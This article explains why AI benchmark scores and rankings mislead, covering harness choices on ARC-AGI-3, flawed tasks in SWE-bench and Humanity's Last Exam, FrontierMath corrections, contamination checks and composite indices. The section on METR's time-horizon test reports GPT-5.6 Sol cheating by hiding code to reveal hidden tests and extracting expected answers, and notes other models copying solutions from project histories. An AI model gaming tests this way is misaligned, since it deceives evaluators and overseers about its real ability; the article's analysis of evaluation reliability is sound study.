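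Rankings also changed when Berriche and colleagues reran all ten models with one set of rules for prompts, limits and marking. Nine of the models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. On the computer-security questions from MMLU, the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47, so models that had ranked high tended to rank low afterwards. The researchers do not claim that their rules are correct. The sample included small specialised models, so the result probably overstates how much a ranking of frontier models would change. GPT-5.4, one of two closed models in the audit, never moved by more than one place.

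### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

Frontier models can still be extremely sensitive to their setup, and ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case. The benchmark is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A model has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with the median for people who completed the same level.

ARC-AGI-3's standard harness is deliberately simple. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that this harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol look much weaker than it was. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, and the model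 lost the record of its early moves.

OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and instead of deleting old messages, it used compaction, which summarises the history when it grows too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI published only the combined effect, so how much each setting contributed is unknown.

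ARC Prize adopted the distinction when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize reports results at six levels of reasoning effort on the semi-private games, which are not public, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

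| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different effort levels. With the Standard harness, more reasoning usually raised the score a great deal, although "Low" did worse than "None", which ARC Prize does not explain. With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly changed the score. Astra scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort, 34 points more than its best result with the Standard harness. The better score also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

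The 62.7% score can be used to compare Astra with other models that had the same minimal interface, while the 99.9% score shows how well Astra can play with the memory features OpenAI built for it. ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but that finding comes from the Provider Adapter runs, as the 99.9% does, and does not apply to the runs that scored 62.7%.

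Many reports mixed scores from the two harnesses. OpenAI's launch post gave 99.9% as Astra's result, and news outlets compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The technology news site The Next Web (TNW) admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. According to TNW, a draft that OpenAI had sent to journalists gave 98.6%. That is ARC Prize's Provider Adapter score at the "Max" effort level, so the later change to 99.9% may only mean that OpenAI switched to the effort level with the highest score.

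Like Astra, Claude Opus 5 gains from a better harness. TNW reports that Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the Standard harness, cleared every level with one that Nvidia built. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Opus 5's 30.2% is therefore weak evidence of which model is better at the games.

### One setup for all models or the best for each

ARC Prize defends its Standard harness as a way to compare companies like for like, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Vals AI similarly uses a plain SWE-bench scaffold so that success depends on the model rather than the software around it. Epoch AI warns that testers who customise a harness for each model risk tuning it to the benchmark. The top score may then go to the company that spent the most engineering time on the test.

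A shared setup also makes it easier for outsiders to test many models at once. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed a full run that the benchmark's owners did with a single scaffold, because the scores did not come from the models' developers.

OpenAI objects that a generic harness does not measure the model people use. It trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and sells them with that feature on, so removing it tests them in a way they are rarely used. The comparison with people supports this objection, because ARC Prize's human players could remember their thinking between moves. A model whose reasoning is discarded after every move is at a disadvantage that has little to do with skill at the games. Withholding a tool such as a code interpreter does not put a model at the same disadvantage, because the human players did not have one either.

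The same setup can also affect models' scores differently. On CAIS's plain scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored 7.2 points below its developer's figure, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points above its developer's figure. Both models had the same tools, but GPT-5.4 apparently relied more on tools that the scaffold lacked.

OpenAI advises people comparing models to use evaluations with its Responses format, retained reasoning and compaction. But these are the settings of OpenAI's products, and a competitor's model may need others. Comparing every model fairly in its best setup would require each company, or an outsider with enough time and money, to prepare those setups. Readers would also have to trust that everyone had made a similar effort.

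The choice of setup should depend on the claim. To say that one model is better than another, a tester needs to run both in the same setup, and preferably in more than one, to see whether the order holds. To say that no current model can do a task, the tester needs the strongest setup available, because a low score in a plain harness may be due only to the harness. In September, ARC-AGI-3 would have supported a false claim of this kind if ARC Prize had published only the Standard result. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two harnesses, and ARC Prize plans to report both. Reporting both is the best solution where someone can afford it, but Astra's two headline runs alone cost about $45,000.

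### Splitting a gap into its parts

When two scores come from different setups, the gap between them has three parts:

observed gap = model gap + setup gap + sampling noise

The model gap is the difference there would be between the two models' scores if both used the same reference setup. The setup gap is how much the first model gains from using its actual setup instead of the reference, minus how much the second model gains from using its own. Sampling noise is chance variation from the particular run or set of questions. The table applies this breakdown to three pairs of scores from this section, in percentage points. It treats each measured score as exact, so some noise remains in every column.

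| Comparison | Reference setup | Observed gap | Model gap | Setup gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (99.9) and GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8) on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | +92.1 | +54.9 | +37.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (57.7) and Claude Opus 4.6 (53.4) on SWE-bench Pro, from their developers | Terminus-2 | +4.3 | −6.2 | +10.5 |
| GPT-5.2 from Epoch AI (74) and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI (76.3) on SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI's setup | −2.3 | +6.0 | −8.3 |

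The setup exaggerates a real lead in the ARC-AGI-3 comparison and reverses the order of the models in the other two. The published scores alone are not enough to tell these cases apart, because that requires testing both models in the same setup.

The split between model and setup also depends on which setup is the reference. Suppose retained reasoning and compaction would add 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the semi-private games, as they did on the public ones, raising it to 32.8%. With the Provider Adapter as the reference, the model would then account for 67.1 points of the observed 92.1-point gap and the setup for 25.0. The two models do not gain equally from the better harness, so neither split is more correct.

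Averaging repeated runs can reduce the noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems by three models in two scaffolds. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at a temperature of 0. That implies a standard deviation of at least 2.1 points for the difference between two single runs. Averaging ten runs of each model would cut this to about 0.7 points, but it would not reduce a 10.5-point gap caused by different setups.

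## Benchmark errors, revisions and leaks

Some scoring problems come from the benchmark rather than the setup. Wrong answer keys and badly written tests can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Contamination, which means that a model's training data contains benchmark tasks or answers, can raise a score above the model's real ability. Cheating during the test can do the same. When the benchmark's owner corrects errors, scores change even though the models have not.

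The invented accounting test shows how each problem affects a saturation date. Suppose the scores given so far come from a flawless 400-question test, and the threshold is 90%. Each row below changes the test in one way.

| Change to the test | Effect on scores | Saturation date |
|---|---|---|
| None | Model B scores 91% | June 2025 |
| 40 answer keys are wrong, and no model gives the wrong answers | Every score falls by about a tenth, so model D gets about 86% | None |
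| Half the questions and answers are in model A's training data, and it gets all of those right | Model A scores 93%, up from 86% | March 2025 |
| The 40 keys are wrong until the university corrects them in April 2026, and it tests only new models afterwards | Model F scores 94% on the corrected test | April 2026 |

With 40 wrong keys, the effective ceiling is exactly 90%, so only a perfect model could reach the threshold. In the last row, regrading the old answers would move the date back to June 2025. If saturation is instead dated by the gap between top models, wrong keys can bring the date forward by squeezing the scores together, while a leak that helps only the leading model widens the gap and delays the date.

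### The ceiling of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

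In 49 of the flawed tasks, the hidden tests that check a model's fix required details missing from the task description. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for extra functionality. One of these tasks described one bug but tested the fixes for three. The other seven had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass any of them honestly, the ceiling would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. More generally,

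effective ceiling = 1 − f + f × g

where f is the share of tasks with flaws and g is the share of those that an able and honest test-taker would pass anyway. If g is a quarter, the ceiling rises to 87.7%, and if it is a half, to 91.8%.

The true ceiling could be higher than 84%. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model might pass some of them legitimately, for example by guessing the required function name from the style of the surrounding code. The ceiling could also be lower, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Some of those may be flawed too, and o3 may have passed them only because it had memorized the original fix.

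Scores have since risen well above 84%. Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, which is 485 of the 500 tasks. Even if the model solved all 418 tasks without known flaws, it must also have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have inferred the hidden requirements, remembered the fixes or found a loophole, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly. A score above the estimated ceiling is therefore a reason to examine the model's answers to those 82 tasks, but it does not prove contamination.

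### What the models remembered

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that was not in the task description. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

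These passes can make a score hard to interpret. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%, or 400 of the 500 tasks. If all 31 passes are among the 82 flawed tasks and count towards that score, the model solved 369 of the other 418, or 88.3%. Its score on the tasks without known flaws would be about eight points higher than its published score, even though memory helped it on the flawed ones. Memory may also have helped on the rest, so the 88.3% could overstate its ability.

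To test for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models: the chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had access to each task's reference fix and had 15 turns to get the model to reveal details of it. All three models reproduced reference fixes or exact details for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

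OpenAI's examples are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the benchmark in training. But OpenAI did not publish a contamination rate for each model, so readers can't calculate how many points this exposure added to a score or how many months it moved a saturation date. OpenAI concludes that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. This conclusion is most convincing for tasks with hidden requirements, where a model that remembers the fix has information that the task description leaves out.

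### The replacement had similar flaws

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and CAIS switched its public dashboard to the new test to measure coding ability more clearly. But scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

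An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. In a parallel review by five software engineers per task, the count was 249. Subtracting the broken tasks would put the highest possible score at 73% by the first count or 66% by the second.

That subtraction makes the ceiling too low, because some broken tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete fixes, which raises scores. The agent review put 30 tasks mainly in this group, and the engineers put about 69 there. Counting those tasks as passable gives ceilings of about 77% and 75%. The record of 80.3% is still higher. To reach it, a model would have to pass at least 26 of the remaining broken tasks by the agent review's count, or 36 by the engineers'.

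A timeline with an 80% threshold would therefore record SWE-bench Pro as saturated because of a score that depends on broken tasks. Copying may also have raised scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

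The selection process for Humanity's Last Exam made errors more likely. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) explains that the benchmark's creators accepted only questions that frontier models had failed. If the answer key is wrong, a correct response is marked as a failure, so the question is more likely to be accepted.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 with wrong answer keys, and the models can answer 70% of the other 950. The filter removes the 665 they answer correctly, leaving 285 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. The error rate rises from 5% to about 15%. Reviewers could have caught some of these errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

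FutureHouse, which develops AI agents for scientific research, used one of its agents and independent experts to check the official answers to 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. If correct answers earned no credit on the contradicted questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 70% in these subjects, or less if some of the answers that depended on interpretation were also wrong.

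*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts judged each one, several models attempted it eight times, and internal reviewers made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to others, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, often because experts disagreed or the question needed specialist knowledge that the reviewers lacked.

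Not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers, because a flawed explanation could also require a revision. The change in scores gives a better idea of the original ceiling. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points overall, and 30 to 40 points on questions with a faulty statement or answer. If their scores on the other questions stayed the same, and both comparisons used the same set, the faulty questions made up roughly a quarter of the exam (8.5 / 35, using the midpoints). That would put the ceiling near 75%, so no model could reach an 80% threshold by answering correctly. The estimate is rough, but it makes a saturation date based on that threshold hard to interpret.

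### FrontierMath before and after its correction

Epoch AI's estimates of the errors in FrontierMath rose sharply as its reviews improved. It first found errors in about 1 in 20 randomly sampled problems. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. An AI-assisted review then flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected edition appeared on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Tier 4, the hardest set, shrank from 50 problems to 43.

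The errors also undermine an earlier estimate of how many problems existing models could solve. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) combined 127 runs of various models on the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers. Together, the runs solved 165 problems, or 57%. GPT-5's total rose more slowly as it made more attempts, and it failed to solve any of ten unsolved problems in another 100 attempts at each. Epoch AI guessed that existing models would solve at most 70% of the problems however often they tried. It attributed failures on 10% of the problems to errors and considered another 20% out of reach.

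The later correction changed or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, so only 57% had no known error. Models had also solved 57%. The match may be a coincidence, and the solved problems are not necessarily the ones without known errors. But many problems that looked too hard probably had faults, such as a wrong answer key, which would make even a capable model fail a hundred times in a row.

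FrontierMath Tier 4 scores from before and after the correction are not comparable. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the corrected one. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts the corrected score at about 75%. A chart that joined the old and new scores would show GPT-5.5's score roughly doubling in June 2026, although the model had not changed.

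The correction can explain almost all of this increase only if GPT-5.5 solved all 12 corrected problems and every private problem it had solved before. The old score corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems, so GPT-5.5 would then have solved 29 of the new edition's 41, or about 71%. If it failed some of the corrected problems, differences in settings or luck must account for more of the rise.

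Benchmark owners can avoid such a break by correcting old scores, but the method depends on the error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two repairs from January 2026. In one problem the grading was wrong, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers, and five model configurations gained credit. In the other the question itself was wrong, so models had to answer a corrected version. Epoch AI retested only those that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two solved it. Each problem was worth about two points, so a correction could change an already recorded date for crossing a threshold if the score was close to it.

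### Testing for leaks

FrontierMath also shows how a benchmark's owner can test for leaks. OpenAI has access to many of the solutions, but Epoch AI withholds others. If OpenAI had trained a model on the solutions it has, the model should do better on those problems than on the rest. In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI reports that in the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of those whose solutions are withheld. In Tier 4, the figures were 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference is statistically significant.

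An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that it could not, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, but the withheld problems might be easier. Running the same comparison on a model from a company without access would help rule that out. The check on the easier tiers is also imprecise because it includes only 53 withheld solutions. The ten-point difference has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so a substantial benefit from access could go undetected.

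A model can also take a shortcut without any leak from the benchmark. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently with help from a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about. The preprint seems to have let the model skip much of the work that the problem was meant to test.

Epoch AI plans to correct for contamination after it occurs in a newer benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As of August 2026, nobody had published a solution to any of them. If a solution appears later, testers can exclude that problem when they compare models trained after the solution came out, and rescore older models on the remaining problems.

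### When cheating decides the score

A model can also cheat during a test without having seen the answers beforehand. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden method as cheating. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

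METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
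| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The standard rule may underestimate the model, which could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most, which is why the interval is so wide.

The same runs can therefore support opposite conclusions about saturation. An estimate of 11.3 hours is within the range that METR's tasks can measure, but 270 hours is so far beyond it that the task suite would count as saturated. The choice of rule also affects the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

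METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged the model not to be far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. Even the lowest estimate could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. METR also believes the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might find a different rate.

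### Who audits the benchmarks

A developer has an incentive to blame its model's failures on the test, or to retire a benchmark on which its progress has slowed. OpenAI's audits therefore deserve scrutiny, although the company reported that its own model was contaminated and later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

Corrected editions can overstate how far errors had held scores down because of how reviewers choose which tasks to check. The February audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find errors that lowered scores and miss tests that accepted bad work. METR's study with software maintainers suggests that SWE-bench's tests are often too lenient. The review of Humanity's Last Exam could have a similar bias, because its automated check highlighted questions on which models' answers differed from the key. A wrong key that matched the models' answers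 would attract less attention.

Outside auditors can have conflicts of interest too. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete on the exam they revised. Epoch AI corrected its own benchmark, which OpenAI funded. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

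Access to the tasks can matter more than who performs the audit. Anyone can inspect the public SWE-bench tasks and challenge OpenAI's judgements, and Zhai and colleagues released their revised questions with notes on the changes. FrontierMath is harder to check because outsiders can see only 12 of its problems. Keeping the rest private reduces the risk of leaks, but it also prevents most mathematicians from looking for errors or checking Epoch AI's corrections.

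## Ranking frontier models from mixed sources

Suppose one leading model scores 90% on GPQA Diamond and another scores 87%. Sampling noise is the easiest part of the three-point gap to quantify. For scores p1 and p2 on n questions, the standard error of the difference is

SE_unpaired = √(p1(1 − p1)/n + p2(1 − p2)/n)

With 198 questions, the two scores have standard errors of 2.1 and 2.4 points, and their difference has a standard error of 3.2 points. The gap is therefore 0.94 standard errors, well short of the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance.

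That formula treats the two scores as independent. A paired formula subtracts the luck that models share when they answer the same questions:

SE_paired = √(SE1² + SE2² − 2ρ × SE1 × SE2)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across the questions. With ρ = 0.5, the error falls to 2.3 points and z rises to 1.3. With the same scores, z would reach 1.96 at about 440 questions, or about 870 without pairing.

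The totals alone, about 178 and 172 correct answers in this example, don't determine ρ. If the models were equally good, the questions that only one of them answered correctly would split between them like coin tosses. Each row below fits both totals.

| How the failures overlap | Only the first model correct | Only the second model correct | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
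| The first model solves everything the second solves | 6 | 0 | 3% |
| ρ is about 0.5 | 13 | 7 | 26% |
| No question defeats both models | 26 | 20 | 46% |

The lead is statistically significant in the first row and unremarkable in the other two, so the totals alone cannot settle the matter.

An unknown difference in setup can outweigh all of this. Suppose it could favour either model, with a standard deviation of 4 points, which is modest compared with the scaffold effects of 11 to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified. The combined error is then √(2.3² + 4²), or 4.6 points, and z drops to 0.65. Adding questions shrinks only the 2.3-point term, so even with unlimited questions the gap would have to reach 7.8 points for z to pass 1.96.

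On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line jobs, the choice of source can change which model ranks first. The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% (± 2.2) in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Fable 5 at 83.1% (± 2.0) in Anthropic's Claude Code. When both models use the Terminus 2 scaffold, Fable 5 leads by 80.4% to 78.2%. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) adds 88.0% for GPT-5.5 from OpenAI's report and 84.3% for Fable 5 from Anthropic's harness. Depending on which of these scores a writer compares, GPT-5.5 could appear as much as 7.6 points ahead or 6.1 points behind.

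### Opus 5.5 and Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 harder tasks. The Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks from the previous edition and repaired 19. It also gave agents eight hours per task so that frontier models would rarely run out of time. The team removed two of the eight tasks for saturation, which it defines for each task as every model in the latest generation of every family solving it five times out of five.

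Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 for work such as long-running coding (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Anthropic's scores, reported in Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*, put it well ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche*, a French comparison of the new models, gives Artificial Analysis results that show the two tied. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) gives results for both models on the older edition of Terminal-Bench, tested in the same scaffold.

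| Tester | Edition | Opus 5.5 | Astra | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.0 | 66.4% | 57.9% | 8.5 |
| Artificial Analysis | 4.0 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 0 |
| Vals AI | 2.1 | 87.64% | 87.27% | 0.37 |

The first two testers nearly agree about Astra. Artificial Analysis had published 59.1% for Astra earlier in September, averaged over three runs. They differ more on Opus 5.5, which scored 6.8 points higher in Anthropic's figures, a difference of four or five tasks. Opus 5.5's lead in Anthropic's figures therefore comes mostly from its own higher score and only slightly from a lower score for Astra.

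The cause of the gap is unclear. According to The Code, Artificial Analysis switched to a minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, for this edition. Anthropic had used the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1. If it did so again, the gap must come from something else, such as reasoning effort, token limits or luck. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5.5 at 65.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks with updated checks. This suggests a score in the mid-60s is achievable, but the new checks may have raised the score.

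Even at face value, Anthropic's 8.5-point lead amounts to five or six tasks. With one attempt per task, z would be about 1.0 if the two sets of results are treated as independent, and about 1.4 if they have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks. Repeated runs would reduce the error from chance within a run, but not the error from having only 66 tasks.

These checks leave the order of the two models uncertain, but they support Astra's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis tested both and found a gap of 19.2 points, which gives a z of about 2.2 even without pairing. On the older edition, Vals AI found a gap of only 1.5 points because both models were near the top of the scale.

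Mixing developers' reported scores with Artificial Analysis's own results would produce a misleading ranking. By late November, Artificial Analysis's *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon second with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra third with 64.1%. Adding the 66.4% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5.5 would place that model second, but Artificial Analysis's own run gave it 59.6%, which is below all three.

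### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A composite index reduces the influence of any single test by combining many. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can do this even when models have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which Epoch AI developed with researchers from Google DeepMind and with that company's funding. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

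score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ makes the curve S-shaped, so it flattens near 0% and 100%.

The fitting program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a penalty for extreme values. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so the researchers fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

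The common scale depends on different models being tested on some of the same benchmarks. If one model was tested on benchmarks X and Y and another on Y and Z, their results on Y link X to Z. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

Saturated benchmarks can stay in the fit. The paper estimates an ability of 2.65 for GPT-5 and 2.51 for o3, both at high reasoning effort. The formula then predicts scores of 93.4% and 92.5% on WinoGrande, but 61% and 51% on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3. The harder test therefore separates these two models much better, while WinoGrande still helps to place weaker models and to link old models with new ones.

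This works only if the curve's maximum matches the highest score a model can get. If errors in the answer key kept every model below 93% on WinoGrande, the formula would give a perfect model an ability of about 2.6. Epoch AI now rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0% and the highest possible score, given the known errors, counts as 100%. The first edition of FrontierMath Tier 4 had errors in 40% of its problems, so a raw score of 30% becomes 50%. The correction assumes that models get no credit on faulty problems, and it can't be applied where nobody has measured the errors.

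When a benchmark is so hard that nearly every model scores close to zero, the data do not show where the curve will start to rise. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason.

#### What the index assumes about mixed sources

The equation has no term for evaluation setup, so any effect of setup shows up in the fit as either ability or unexplained error. Ho and colleagues say that external results generally come from different scaffolds, and the current index takes most of its benchmarks from outside leaderboards and developer reports.

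Unrelated setup effects partly cancel when scores are averaged. If they have a standard deviation of 4 points on each of ten equally informative benchmarks, the standard error of the average is about 1.3 points. But if a company always gives its own model a better scaffold than outsiders use, the model gains on every benchmark, and adding more such scores will not remove the advantage.

Epoch AI also keeps each model's highest score on a benchmark across reasoning levels and API providers. For Terminal-Bench, it lists only the best combination of agent and model. Using the highest score is sensible for estimating a model's best performance, but it favours models that many people have tested. If runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten will be about 2.3 points above the average.

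Assuming a single ability also hides specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the fit predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Two models with equal index values can therefore suit different jobs.

In the 2025 fit, the ten strongest models were within about 0.2 units of one another. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so less than five months of progress separated first from tenth. The chart's error bars show how far the researchers could move one model's ability before the fit became 5% worse. They are not confidence intervals, and readers cannot use them to test whether one model is ahead of another.

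### Benchmarks counted twice

Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit without adding information. This risk applies to ECI, which includes separate entries for two tiers of FrontierMath and two editions of OSWorld, a test of computer use.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, propose a correction for overlap between benchmarks. They collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which cover 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Like ECI, their method fits a curve to each benchmark. It then uses a language model to compare the benchmarks' descriptions and gives less weight to those that closely resemble many others. Two identical benchmarks that resemble no others each get half the normal weight.

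To test the weighting, the researchers added copies of existing benchmarks and measured how far models moved in the ranking. With complete copies, models moved an average of 1.95 places under equal weighting and 0.63 under the new method.

The advantage can reverse when models report different benchmarks. Suppose a coding test appears twice, and each entry gets half the normal weight. Coding then gets full weight for a model with scores in both entries, but only half for a model with a score in one. Lin and Lin solve this by calculating each model's weights from the benchmarks it reports. In their controlled tests, this removed the reversal.

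The method makes rankings more stable but not clearly more accurate. When the researchers withheld some benchmarks and predicted how models would rank on them, density weighting did no better than equal weighting. Keeping more benchmarks did help. Among models with at least three scores in the smaller set, the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.804 with a selection of ten benchmarks to 0.839 with the full collection. Similar descriptions also don't always mean that benchmarks are duplicates, since two tests of "agentic coding" may measure different skills.

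### When an index changes edition

Artificial Analysis avoids most of the missing data by running a small set of tests itself, but it changes the set often. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of the test results. In version 4.1, from June 2026, GDPval, a test of professional tasks, counted for 20%, Terminal-Bench 2.1 for 16% and GPQA for 6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By September, version 4.3 had cut GDPval to 10%, replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0 at 10%, and dropped GPQA. AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work, had become the largest component at 15%.

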